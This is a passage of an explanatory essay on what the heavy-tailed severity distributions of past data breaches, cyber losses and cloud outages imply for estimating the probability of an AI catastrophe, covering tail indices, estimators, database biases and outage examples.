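# What the severity of past software failures implies for the probability of AI catastrophe

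## Severity distributions, base rates and priors

The severity distribution of software failures describes how often failures of each size occur, given that a failure has occurred. Most data breaches, outages, faulty updates and exploited security flaws cost little, and a few cost a great deal. Insurers study this distribution because they have to price the risk of the expensive ones. If past software failures are a guide, the distribution also bears on how likely AI is to cause a far worse one. The answer depends on the number of deaths or sum of money that a forecaster counts as an "AI catastrophe", and a probability is meaningless unless that threshold is stated.

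### Frequency and severity

Any such forecast needs two quantities: how often failures happen, and how bad they are when they do. Their product is the rate of severe events:

annual rate of events above x = failures per year × P(loss greater than x)

Actuaries treat claim frequency and severity separately because they can change independently. *Loss Data and Insurance Activities*, a chapter of an open textbook, examines claims from a Wisconsin fund that insures the property of towns, counties and school districts. Between 2009 and 2010, the number of claims per policyholder rose only from 1.22 to 1.24, while the average claim rose from $4,572 to $20,452. A single claim of $12.9 million accounted for most of the increase in the average and nearly half of the total dollar amount claimed in 2010. Half of the policyholders who made claims that year had an average claim below $4,951.

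The same multiplication works for software. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analyses cybercrime complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices rural France. It models the arrival of large losses as a random process with a steady average rate, and their size with a separate distribution. About 200 complaints a quarter, or 800 a year, reported damage above roughly €10,000. Under the fitted distribution, about 6% of those would exceed €100,000, or fewer than 50 a year.

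### The shapes a tail can take

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its largest values. The usual benchmark is the exponential distribution, in which

P(X > x) = e^(−x/m)

where X is the size of a loss and m is the mean. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose large values thin out more slowly than any exponential. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) puts the idea in terms of the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a loss that has already reached x stops within the next dollar. For an exponential the hazard rate is constant. If it sinks towards zero as x grows, the tail is heavy: the bigger a loss already is, the less reason there is to expect it to stop soon.

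The power law is the heavy tail that matters most here. In its simplest form, the Pareto distribution, no loss is smaller than a minimum θ, and above that minimum

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. A distribution can have a power-law tail without following the formula everywhere. *Economic Networks* (2022), a textbook, requires only that x^α × P(X > x) approach a positive constant as x grows, which places no restriction on small and middling values. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, note that few real quantities obey a power law over their whole range, and that more often it holds only above some minimum. Their α is the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the tail index, so the range of 2 to 3 that they call typical corresponds to a tail index of 1 to 2.

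The main rival to the power law is the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve:

P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln X. A lognormal arises when many random factors multiply one another. It is heavy-tailed but eventually falls faster than any power law, though the difference may be visible only over a wide range of x. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, rewrote the lognormal as a power law whose exponent rises with x. With σ = 3.4, the exponent rises by only 0.3 while x grows a thousandfold, so the curve could be mistaken for a true power law over that range. With σ = 1.25, it rises by about 1.5 while x grows a hundredfold, which is much easier to detect. Similar processes can also produce both distributions. Random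 proportional growth alone produces a lognormal, but if a small addition keeps the smallest values from shrinking towards zero, the same process can settle into a power law.

### What the tail index means

One calculation gives α a practical meaning. Take an event that is already in a power-law tail, with a loss above x. The chance that its loss also exceeds 10x is

P(X > 10x) / P(X > x) = 10^(−α)

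The chance doesn't depend on the starting point x, so it is the same for the step from $1 million to $10 million as for the step from $1 billion to $10 billion. It is 20% at α = 0.7, 10% at α = 1, and 2.5% at α = 1.6. Small differences in α compound with each further tenfold step. The last row of the table shows a lognormal with σ = 2, starting from a loss ten times the median.

| Tail | Chance of exceeding 10x | Chance of exceeding 100x | Chance of exceeding 1,000x |
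|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.7 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Power law, α = 1.6 | 2.5% | 0.06% | 0.0016% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0.0017% |

Over the first step, the lognormal looks much like a power law with α near 1. By the third, it has fallen to the level of a power law with α = 1.6. An exponential tail falls far faster. If the mean loss is $1 million, the probability that a loss above $10 million also exceeds $100 million is e^(−90), or about 10^(−39).

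The table also shows why the tail index can matter more than the number of failures. Doubling the frequency of failures doubles the frequency of events of every size. Lowering α from 1.6 to 0.7 leaves the rate at the threshold unchanged but raises the rate of events a thousand times larger than the threshold about 500-fold. Power laws with α near 1 do appear in the history of disasters. The LessWrong post *analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* gives rates of 0.02 a year for catastrophes that kill 1% of a population and 0.002 a year for those that kill 10%.

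Analysts rarely know the full distribution behind their data, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare large values, lets them work with the top of it alone. For losses above a high threshold u, the standard model is the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, so a ξ of 0.5 means an α of 2. When ξ is zero, the distribution is exponential, and when ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains the theorem that justifies using this family. If the distribution of excesses over a threshold settles into a stable shape as the threshold rises, that shape must be one of these three. The theorem does not establish how high the threshold must be,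 and fitting a tail and extrapolating it beyond the data raise further problems.

### Infinite means

A power law with α of 1 or less has an infinite mean. If losses are divided into tenfold bands, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million, each band adds 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean as the band below it. At α = 1.6 each band adds a quarter as much as the last, so the total converges. At α = 1 every band adds the same amount, and at α = 0.7 each adds twice as much as the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit. The average of losses drawn from such a distribution never settles, because a new loss large enough to move it eventually arrives.

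Chen and Wang accept that the world contains a finite amount of money and that any sample has a finite average. They still defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the observed losses better, and because capping the losses by hand can give unstable or misleading answers. For example, at α = 0.7, raising a distant cap tenfold roughly doubles the mean, so the "average loss" depends mostly on where the cap is set. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that even when such a model fits well, nobody can be sure that any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean distribution.

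Chen and Wang collect estimates of α that include 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Published values for cyber losses fall both above and below 1. Whether α exceeds 1 is decisive for an insurer, because a premium starts from the expected loss, which is infinite when α is 1 or less. It matters less for a forecaster of catastrophe, because P(X > x) and the annual rate of events above a stated threshold are finite even when the mean is infinite.

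### Base rates, reference classes and priors

Suppose an insurer has to price a policy for a 17-year-old with a small two-door car. The insurer looks at the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, and the frequency of claims among them is the base rate. *Vehicle choice can exacerbate teen drivers' risk* (2014), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a rate of 15.4 collision claims per 100 cars insured for a year, for drivers aged 15 to 17 in cars of that type. If the insurer uses this figure as its starting estimate for the new customer, that estimate is the prior, the probability held before weighing any evidence specific to the case.

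A year without a claim should lower the estimate, and a crash should raise it. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio between the probability of the evidence if the outcome is coming and its probability if it is not. Insurers do something similar when they adjust premiums to a customer's claims history. In the Wisconsin fund, a clean record helped predict how often policyholders would claim, but not how large their claims would be. Those with no claim in the previous two years went on to file 0.31 claims a year, against 1.50 for the rest, though part of the gap may reflect size, since a large county has more buildings to damage than a village. The average severity of their claims was almost the same, at $30,499 for those with no recent claim and $31,365 for the rest.

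The prior depends on the choice of reference class. If the same teenager drives a very large SUV, the base rate drops to 5.4. If the insurer ignores age and uses figures for drivers of 35 to 50, the base rate is between 3.4 and 7.5, depending on the vehicle. All of these frequencies are correct, and the data alone do not determine which one suits the new customer. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that also starts from car insurance, argues that existential risk from AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other", though it concedes that the difference from other cases is one of degree. Someone who accepts past software as the reference class for AI needs a base rate for the frequency of failures and a tail index for their severity, and may have good reason to borrow only one of them from past software.

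### Accidents, attacks and flaws

People use "software failure" to refer to accidents, attacks and flaws. In an accident, nobody intends harm, as when an engineer ships a faulty update or leaves a database open to the internet. In an attack, somebody causes the failure on purpose. Flaws are the defects in code that make accidents and attacks possible, and a flaw may sit in a program for years without hurting anyone. A catalogue of flaws is therefore a count of opportunities for harm, and a flaw's danger rating is a judgement about the harm it could cause, which cannot substitute for an actual loss in a severity distribution.

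Accidents and attacks may produce losses with different tails, because attackers pick targets, look for the most valuable data and adapt to defences. According to Dacorogna and colleagues, companies long classed computer failures as operational risk, which covers losses from breakdowns and mistakes, and cyber risk became a separate class as malicious attacks came to cause more of the failures. Studies disagree on whether the data justify this separation. Cohen and colleagues, using 30,000 cases from the insurance broker AON, found cyber losses very similar to other operational losses, while Eling and Wirfs concluded that they differ.

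Pooling the two can mislead about the worst cases. Suppose 99% of failures follow a power law with α = 1.6 and 1% follow one with α = 0.7, both above the same minimum loss. The rare kind is barely visible near the minimum, but it accounts for most of the events beyond about 165 times the minimum. A single curve fitted to all the failures will mostly describe the common kind, even though most of the worst cases are of the rare kind.

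### Measures of severity

The severity of a failure can also be measured in different ways. Breach databases usually list the number of records exposed, while insurers count money, operators count hours of downtime, and safety investigators count deaths. In May 2021, attackers forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States. A count of exposed records would have missed most of that harm.

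Converting losses to another currency doesn't change α, because it multiplies every loss by the same factor. Switching to another kind of harm usually does change it. If the number of records exposed has a tail index α, and cost grows as the k-th power of that number, then the tail index of cost is α/k. For example, if α = 0.7 for records and cost grows as the square root (k = 0.5), the tail index of cost is 1.4. For the same incidents, measuring cost instead of records lowers the chance of a tenfold larger event from 20% to 4% and turns an infinite mean into a finite one.

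The measures also have different ceilings. Downtime ends when engineers restore the system or its users replace it. Deaths cannot exceed the population, and they require software that controls something able to kill, such as a vehicle or a medical device, so most failures that are expensive in dollars cause no deaths. The choice of measure affects comparisons even in the well-documented case of young drivers. *Teenagers*, an IIHS overview by Weast, reports that drivers aged 16 to 19 have more than four times the crash rate per mile of drivers aged 20 and over, but only about three times the rate of fatal crashes. A forecast of an AI catastrophe defined by a number of deaths therefore needs a tail estimated from deaths, or an explicit assumption about how deaths grow with dollars or records.

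## Data breaches and cyber losses

Nobody keeps a complete register of software failures and what they cost, so researchers use databases that companies and non-profits compile from news reports, court records and official breach notices. Most entries are data breaches with a count of the records exposed, and far fewer give a loss in dollars. Published tail indices for these data run from about 0.4 to 1.2. The chance that a loss above the tail threshold is at least ten times that threshold is therefore about 40% at the lowest index and 6% at the highest.

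### Stolen identities, 2000 to 2008

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analysed 956 incidents, mainly in the United States, in which organisations lost personal data such as credit card and social security numbers. The incidents came from an Open Security Foundation catalogue covering 2000 to November 2008. The largest, an intrusion at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million identities. For incidents above about 70,000 identities, the number of identities lost followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1 across more than three powers of ten.

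To check the power law, Maillart and Sornette fitted a more flexible curve, the stretched exponential, which has two parameters and becomes a power law as one of them approaches zero. A likelihood-ratio test can therefore show whether the second parameter improves the fit enough to justify including it. For incidents above 70,000 identities, it did not. Below that size, the catalogue held fewer incidents than the power law implies, which they attribute to missing reports. The catalogue included no thefts from home computers, although one estimate at the time was that criminals controlled 100 to 150 million of the world's 600 million computers.

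Incidents became much more frequent until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of their sizes was the same before and after that date, within statistical error. It was also the same, within that error, across businesses, schools, government agencies and medical organisations. Because α is below 1, the total number of stolen identities grows faster than the number of incidents, so twice as many incidents produce roughly 2.7 times as many stolen identities.

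Maillart and Sornette also propose an explanation for the value 0.7. Using 269 universities and 105 listed companies, they found that the largest losses grew as about the 1.3th power of an organisation's number of employees. Organisation sizes follow a power law with α close to 1 (Zipf's law), so losses that grow as the 1.3th power of size have an α of 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is within the error of the measured value. Because organisation size alone roughly accounts for the measured value, they infer that once intruders are inside an organisation, taking many records is hardly more difficult than taking a few. If they are right, α mostly reflects how unevenly data is spread across organisations, and there is no reason to expect the same value for failures whose harm depends on something else.

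### A lognormal fit and its forecasts

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found a different distribution of breach sizes in another catalogue, kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit. It listed 4,571 breaches that became public in the United States between 2005 and September 2015, of which 2,253 had a record count. Edwards and colleagues fitted more than 20 distributions to the whole range of sizes, and only the lognormal passed a standard test of fit. Most breaches were small, with a median of 383 records for negligent breaches, such as a lost laptop, and 3,141 for malicious ones.

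This conflicts with the power law less than it seems to. Maillart and Sornette fitted only the largest incidents, and Edwards and colleagues regard that power law as indistinguishable from the upper part of their lognormal. Their fitted parameters support this, since the curves fall above 70,000 records at an average rate equivalent to an α of about 0.65. The explanation based on organisation size has less support, because a preliminary check of American universities found no significant correlation between enrolment and breach size. The lognormal fits poorly above a million records, which Edwards and colleagues attribute either to chance or to large breaches being more likely to become known.

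"Hype and Heavy Tails" found no upward trend in either the size or the frequency of breaches. Its model allowed the typical size to change over time, but a constant size fit best after a penalty for extra parameters. A separate check on breaches of at least 500,000 records gave the same result. Heavy-tailed data can easily appear to have a trend when there is none. The security company Symantec had reported a 493% rise in exposed records between 2012 and 2013, which fell to 282% after the size of one breach was corrected from 200 million records to 3.1 million. In simulations with no trend, 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons still showed a rise of 282%.

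Edwards and colleagues also published dated forecasts, which is rare in this literature. They simulated breaches day by day and estimated a 53.6% chance that the United States would see at least one breach of 10 million records or more between 15 September 2015 and 16 September 2016. Sixteen days into that period, the credit bureau Experian disclosed that intruders had taken data on about 15 million people who had applied for service from T-Mobile. The forecast event had happened, but one success is only weak evidence for a forecast so close to even odds. The same breach would have supported a rival model that gave it a 90% chance only 1.7 times as strongly.

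The model's three-year forecast is a harder test. It gave a 16.2% chance of a breach of at least 130 million records, the largest size in its data, by September 2018. In 2017 Yahoo announced that a theft four years earlier had exposed nearly 3 billion accounts. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) cites this as the largest recorded breach. The fitted lognormal parameters imply about a 0.3% chance of a breach that large within three years, while a power law with α = 0.7 starting from the same 16.2% implies about 2%. One event chosen after the fact cannot decide between the two curves, and Yahoo accounts worldwide are a looser unit than sensitive records in the United States. Still, the model failed in the part of the range where it already fitted badly.

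### Two ways to estimate a tail index

Estimates of α for cyber losses mostly come from one of two methods, and both use only the largest events. Suppose that the four largest losses in a database are $400 million, $50 million, $20 million and $12 million, and that the fifth, at $10 million, serves as the cut-off u. The Hill estimator first divides each loss by the cut-off, which gives 40, 5, 2 and 1.2. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 3.69, 1.61, 0.69 and 0.18, and their average is 1.54. In a power law this average should be close to 1/α, so the estimate is 1/1.54, or 0.65. For k losses above the cut-off,

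α = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

The log-rank estimator fits a straight line instead. It ranks the losses from the largest down, so that $400 million has rank 1 and $12 million has rank 4. In a power law, the number of losses above x is proportional to x^(−α), so the logarithm of the rank falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the size, and the slope of the line is −α. Gabaix and Ibragimov showed that subtracting one half from each rank reduces the bias in small samples:

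ln(rank − ½) = a − α ln(size)

The constant a sets the height of the line. An ordinary least-squares fit to the same four losses gives α = 0.55.

Four losses are far too few for either estimate to be reliable. The standard error is roughly α/√k for the Hill estimator and α√(2/k) for the log-rank estimator, where k is the number of losses in the tail, so halving the error takes four times as many losses. Lowering the cut-off adds losses to the tail, but setting it too low includes ordinary losses that do not follow the power law.

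Eling and colleagues tested eight automatic rules for choosing the cut-off on simulated losses whose true tail index they knew. Even the two best rules tended to make tails look heavier than they were. In samples of 100 losses from a generalised Pareto distribution with a true α of 1.5, the Hill estimates were on average about 0.3 too low and the log-rank estimates about 0.2 too low. At a true α of 1, the log-rank bias fell to about 0.03. Eling and colleagues therefore rely on the log-rank results.

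### Three databases compared

Eling and colleagues made the widest comparison available, applying both estimators to three databases. The first came from Advisen, a data company that serves insurers, and contained 111,253 cyber incidents from around the world, more than 80% of them American. Only 5,789 of the incidents since 2001 had a known financial loss. The second, SAS OpRisk Global, collects publicly reported operational losses above $100,000. It does not label the cyber cases, so Eling and colleagues searched the descriptions and found 2,123. The third, from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, contained 6,733 breaches with a record count by the end of 2019, but no dollar figures.

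The table gives the results at the cut-offs that Eling and colleagues prefer. The intervals belong to the log-rank estimates.

| Database and unit | Cause | Events in the tail | α, Hill | α, log-rank | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, dollars | Malicious | 87 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen, dollars | Negligent | 34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS, dollars | Malicious | 67 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
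| SAS, dollars | Negligent | 43 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| Advisen, people or accounts affected | Malicious | 332 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Advisen, people or accounts affected | Negligent | 27 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.35–1.14 |
| Clearinghouse, records | Malicious | 572 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |
| Clearinghouse, records | Negligent | 1,218 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46–0.54 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber risk has an infinite mean in most cases. For records in the Clearinghouse data, the whole interval lies far below 1, so the conclusion is secure if the tail is a power law. The evidence for monetary losses is much weaker. The four tails contain between 34 and 87 events each, and three of the four intervals include 1, so those data are compatible with either a finite or an infinite mean.

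The two databases of financial losses also differ on which failures have the heavier tail. In Advisen it is accidents (a tail exponent of 0.64, against 0.90 for attacks), and in SAS it is attacks (0.97, against 1.15 for accidents). Judging by the intervals, neither difference is statistically convincing, at about 1.25 standard errors in Advisen and 0.6 in SAS. But the choice of database greatly changes the estimate for accidents. The chance that an accidental loss above the threshold exceeds a thousand times the threshold is 1.2% with Advisen's exponent and 0.035% with SAS's.

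The SAS database also lists operational losses that had nothing to do with computers. The log-rank estimates for these losses are 1.05 for malicious events and 1.11 for negligent ones, close to the values for cyber losses. This evidence suggests that losses from software failures have about the same tail as losses from fraud, error and misconduct in general.

### Mix, cut-off and unit

The word "negligent" covers very different accidents, and the databases contain them in different proportions. Eling and colleagues note that Advisen has more cases in which someone disclosed data by mistake, which tend to be cheap. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) gives a finer breakdown of a slightly different extract from Advisen, in which 217 unintentional disclosures cost an average of $1.3 million, while 44 errors in the electronic processing of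 orders, purchases and the like cost an average of $77 million. A sample that combines many cheap disclosures with a few very expensive processing errors will have a wide spread of losses and hence a low α. SAS leaves out losses below $100,000 and so excludes much of the cheap group.

In a pure power law, a minimum of $100,000 would leave α unchanged. Real tails don't follow a power law exactly, so the estimate depends on the cut-off. The clearest example is the number of people affected by negligent incidents in Advisen. One rule for the cut-off kept 2,055 events and gave α = 0.38, while a second kept 27 events from the same data and gave 0.74. Eling and colleagues then tried two further rules, which gave 0.62 and 0.88, and settled on 0.74 as the more reliable. In the Clearinghouse data, the preferred cut-off for negligent breaches keeps 1,218 out of 1,553, or 78% of the sample, which is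 too many to represent only the tail. However, a stricter rule that kept 172 breaches gave 0.44, so the low value there does not come from the cut-off alone. The Clearinghouse data also extend 11 years beyond those of Maillart and Sornette, into a period with much larger breaches.

Tails also depend on whether losses are measured in records or money. They are generally heavier for records, and one reason may be that the cost per record falls as breaches grow. Edwards and colleagues compare two cost formulas. One assumes a flat $201 per record. In the other, by the analyst Jay Jacobs, cost grows as the 0.76th power of the number of records. Over three years, the flat rate implied total losses of up to $179 billion, while Jacobs's formula implied no more than $20 billion. Under Jacobs's formula, a tail index of 0.43 for records becomes 0.57 for dollars, and 0.7 becomes 0.92.

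Converting record counts into money assumes a stable relationship between the two, which may not exist. Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of records affected and the size of the loss. A stolen record cost far more in some industries than in others. A tail estimated from record counts is therefore weak evidence about the tail of financial losses.

Despite these problems, the Advisen losses look much like a power law with α a little below 1. Shevchenko and colleagues had 4,667 events with a known loss from 2008 to 2020. The median loss was about $108,000 and the mean was $16.8 million, and the largest 0.5% of losses added up to about as much as all the rest. About 1.4% of the losses exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. The ratio of those shares implies an α of about 0.9, the same as the log-rank estimate for malicious events, but only about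 eight losses exceeded $1 billion.

### Insurance claims, premiums and police complaints

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) based a recent re-estimate on insurance claims, which do not depend on publicity as the Advisen, SAS and Clearinghouse data do. They used a language model, Google's Gemini, to sort claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses that shared a cause with others. They identified more than 150 events with at least two victims and measured each by its number of claimants, adjusted for the number of claims in that year's data. A hand check of 300 of the shared-cause claims found four errors.

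The estimate was α = 0.74, close to the value that Maillart and Sornette had found for stolen identities 18 years earlier. The data passed a test for consistency with a power law. Henderson and colleagues also tried a lognormal and a power law whose tail eventually drops off. Both fitted slightly better, but the differences were far from significant, and they kept the plain power law because they wanted a worst case. Their estimate describes how many organisations one event hits, so it applies to financial losses only if the average loss per victim stays the same as events grow.

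Insurance premiums suggest a lighter tail. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) searched for the loss distributions that would justify the pricing rules 26 American insurers had filed with regulators. According to the literature review by Eling and colleagues, the gamma and lognormal distributions fitted best. The gamma can be strongly skewed, but its tail falls almost as fast as an exponential, so it is not heavy-tailed.

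Cyber insurance premiums are weak evidence about extreme losses. If a policy has no deductible and pays out up to a limit L, the expected payment per loss is the area under P(X > x) from zero to L, where X is the size of the loss, so the shape of the curve beyond L has no effect on it. Eling and colleagues report that insurers mostly offer cover below $1 million, and a premium for such a policy contains almost no information about losses of $100 million. Premiums also reflect insurers' beliefs, which may be wrong for events they have never had to pay for.

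The complaints to the French Gendarmerie also suggest a lighter tail. Dacorogna and colleagues conclude that the expected loss is finite, which means α is above 1. Their 6% chance of a tenfold larger loss corresponds to an α of about 1.2 between €10,000 and €100,000. The database contains 208,037 complaints from July 2015 to April 2019, but about 70% state no financial damage.

These victims differ greatly from those in Advisen. Most were private individuals, and fraud made up 87.5% of the complaints with damage of €500 or more. A fraudster can take only what a person has or can borrow, so the limit on these losses is far lower than it would be for a multinational company. The finite mean is a sound result about fraud against individuals, but it is little guide to the losses from a faulty system at a large firm.

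Dacorogna and colleagues also checked their extreme values more carefully than most, comparing the 1,100 largest amounts with the written complaints one by one. The most common mistake was a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. Such errors push losses into the tail, so a database that nobody has checked by hand can appear to have a heavier tail than the actual losses do.

### Late and missing reports

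An incident can take years to reach a database. On average, someone first noticed an incident 182 days after it occurred, and Advisen added it to its database another 836 days later. The medians were 33 and 538 days. Recent years therefore always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. Shevchenko and colleagues saw the number of recorded incidents fall after 2016 in every major industry at once, and attributed the fall to late reports because such a uniform improvement in security was implausible.

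Eling and colleagues corrected for the delay in two stages, one for each of these waits. They estimated from older incidents what share of the eventual total has appeared after each month, and used that share to scale up the incomplete counts for recent months. The corrected number of malicious incidents in Advisen grew roughly exponentially for two decades. They could not correct the losses in the same way because too few incidents had a dollar figure.

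Eling and colleagues found no comparable change in severity. Losses from attacks did not clearly shift towards larger amounts, and in both databases of monetary losses, losses from accidents became smaller in the most recent years. Like Maillart and Sornette, they saw many more failures with roughly the same spread of sizes. That would support using a tail index estimated from past failures even when the frequency has changed greatly, but other studies in their review found that severity had increased. Jung (2021) found that the severity of breaches jumped in 2014, and Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2021) found that hacks were becoming both larger and more frequent. Eling and colleagues are also inconsistent about the tail. They write in their introduction that it grew heavier for attacks, but their detailed results show it growing heavier for accidents.

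Missing reports can distort α more than late ones, because the size of a loss may affect whether it is reported at all. Suppose that a loss ten times larger is twice as likely to enter the database. The recorded tail index is then lower than the true one by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, so a true α of 1.2 appears as 0.9. The distortion disappears above the size at which nearly every loss becomes public. Breaches of millions of records may already be above that size. It is doubtful that financial losses are, since only 3.5% of the incidents that Shevchenko and colleagues examined had a recorded loss, and a large settlement or fine is more likely to make the news than a small one.

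Eling and colleagues tested for such a bias using American breach notification laws, which took effect on different dates in different states. If companies had previously left small breaches unreported, a new law should have led them to report more of these, and the typical recorded breach should have become smaller. In states with at least ten incidents in each period, they compared financial loss, the number of people affected, and the victim's revenue and workforce in the six months before and after each law. Most tests showed no significant change, and Eling and colleagues concluded that selection was not a serious problem.

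The test is too weak to support much confidence. With as few as ten incidents on each side, it could detect only a large shift. Some comparisons used t-tests, which compare averages, and averages are unstable when α is near or below 1. The laws also apply only to personal data, and they require companies to tell people about a breach but not to state how much it cost. Even if a law led companies to disclose every breach, the reported dollar losses could therefore remain as selective as before.

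## Outages, faulty updates and fatal software errors

Breach databases depend on what companies disclose, but the organisations that run software also log their own failures, including many that never reach a newspaper or a court. Outage logs mainly cover failures without an attacker, such as a faulty update or a wrong setting, which are the closest precedent for an AI system that malfunctions by itself. Few record financial losses. Some measure severity in hours of downtime or staff time, and others only count failures.

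### Counts and durations

*Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services* (2025), a Google study, uses three years of incident records from services with billions of users. It fits 55 standard distributions to the number of outages per day, week and month. The beta and wrapped Cauchy distributions fitted best, and outages with one type of cause, such as a data migration, often came in more extreme bursts than outages as a whole. An extreme event in this study is a day or week with many outages. The fits don't include how long each outage lasted or what it cost, so they can't be used to estimate a tail index for severity.

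*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) lists 597 unplanned outages at 32 public cloud services between 2009 and 2015, drawn from news stories and companies' own post-mortems. About 69% had a reported duration. The median ranged from 1.5 to 24 hours, depending on the cause, but almost every cause led to at least one outage of more than 50 hours, and the longest lasted 264 hours. Upgrades were the most common known cause, at 16%. Many of these upgrades had passed their tests and failed only when engineers released them to the full system.

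News stories favour long outages. Paavolainen (2016), in *Observed Availability of Cloud Services*, instead used the incident notices of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, which described 139 outages over one year, lasting 130 minutes on average. *Failure Analysis of Big Cloud Service Providers Prior to and During Covid-19* (2022) reports that in a later period AWS, Microsoft and Google fixed 80% of their outages within ten hours, though one Microsoft outage in 2018 lasted 120 hours.

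*Obscured by the cloud* (Dunne and Malone, 2017) analyses a company's internal log of all 331 outages of its cloud system over 18 months. A Pareto distribution, which is a power law, fit the gaps between outages, but a lognormal fit the repair times. Outage durations also vary less than financial losses. The longest outage that Gunawi and colleagues found was at most about 200 times the median for its type of cause, whereas the largest cyber losses in the Advisen database are about 10,000 times the median loss.

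Long outages often continue after engineers have fixed the original fault. *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow* (Gupta, 2025) reconstructs an AWS failure that began late on 19 October 2025, when two copies of an automated program updated the same address record. The slower copy checked that its plan was current, but by the time it applied the plan, the faster copy had installed a newer one. The old plan overwrote the new one, and because the faster copy had deleted the old plan, the record was left empty. Other programs could no longer find one of Amazon's main databases. Engineers restored the record after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but by then the system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost its connections to many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all at once and became overloaded, and its backlog then overloaded the network. Normal service returned 14 hours after the failure began.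 Gunawi and colleagues found similar "recovery storms" in older outages.

The measured size of an outage also depends on who reports it. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis et al., 2025) compares operators' reports with users' complaints. When the code-hosting service GitHub failed on 13 July 2020, its engineers began investigating at 4:06 UTC, but no users complained until people in Europe started work. The paper converts complaints into a severity score between 0 and 1, and everything above the 95th percentile scores 1. The scores therefore cannot distinguish a bad outage from the worst on record, though they suit the paper's purpose of testing fault-tolerant software.

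Even logs of AI services mostly record problems with computers and networks. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) identifies infrastructure as the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Such logs can be used to measure how often an AI service stops working, but they contain little information about how much harm it does while it is working.

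### What outages cost

In the latest survey by the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres, 47% of operators reported an impactful outage in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020 (Uptime Institute, 2026). Of those with an outage, 10% rated their worst one serious or severe, the same share as a year earlier.

Only 77 respondents estimated a cost. Their worst outage cost less than $100,000 for 29% of them, between $100,000 and $1 million for 52%, and more than $1 million for 19%. Of the outages that cost at least $100,000, about 27% exceeded $1 million. A power law with an α of about 0.57 would give that share. That would be a very heavy tail, but the sample is so small that anything from 0.4 to 0.8 is plausible. Asking for each operator's worst outage also biases the estimate by overrepresenting expensive outages. Power failures were the leading cause, at 56%, so the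 estimate is weak evidence about software.

In Uptime's *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) collected 122 publicly reported outages from 2025 and classed 7% as severe. They warn that the collection favours large, public-facing services and is not representative. Their ten examples of severe outages include four software or configuration failures, at Barclays, Microsoft, AWS and Cloudflare, and three ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar cost an estimated £1.9 billion and stopped production for five weeks, and the attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer halted online sales for 46 days. The AWS failure lasted hours and the Barclays failure days. An operator can usually undo its own mistake, but the victim of an attack may have to rebuild systems it can no longer trust.

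Cost estimates are also incomplete. A configuration error that took Facebook offline in October 2021 cost the company at least $60 million in advertising revenue, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), but that figure leaves out losses to businesses that could not reach their customers through Facebook. Averages can also improve while the worst cases get worse, as Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) reports for availability at the big cloud providers.

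### A tail that grew lighter

*Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (Kuypers and Maillart, 2018) uses a much more detailed record, a large American organisation's log of 60,767 security incidents from November 2008 to January 2015. The log covers both accidents and attacks, from lost laptops to malware. Severity here means the hours that staff spent on an incident, so it excludes lost business and lawsuits.

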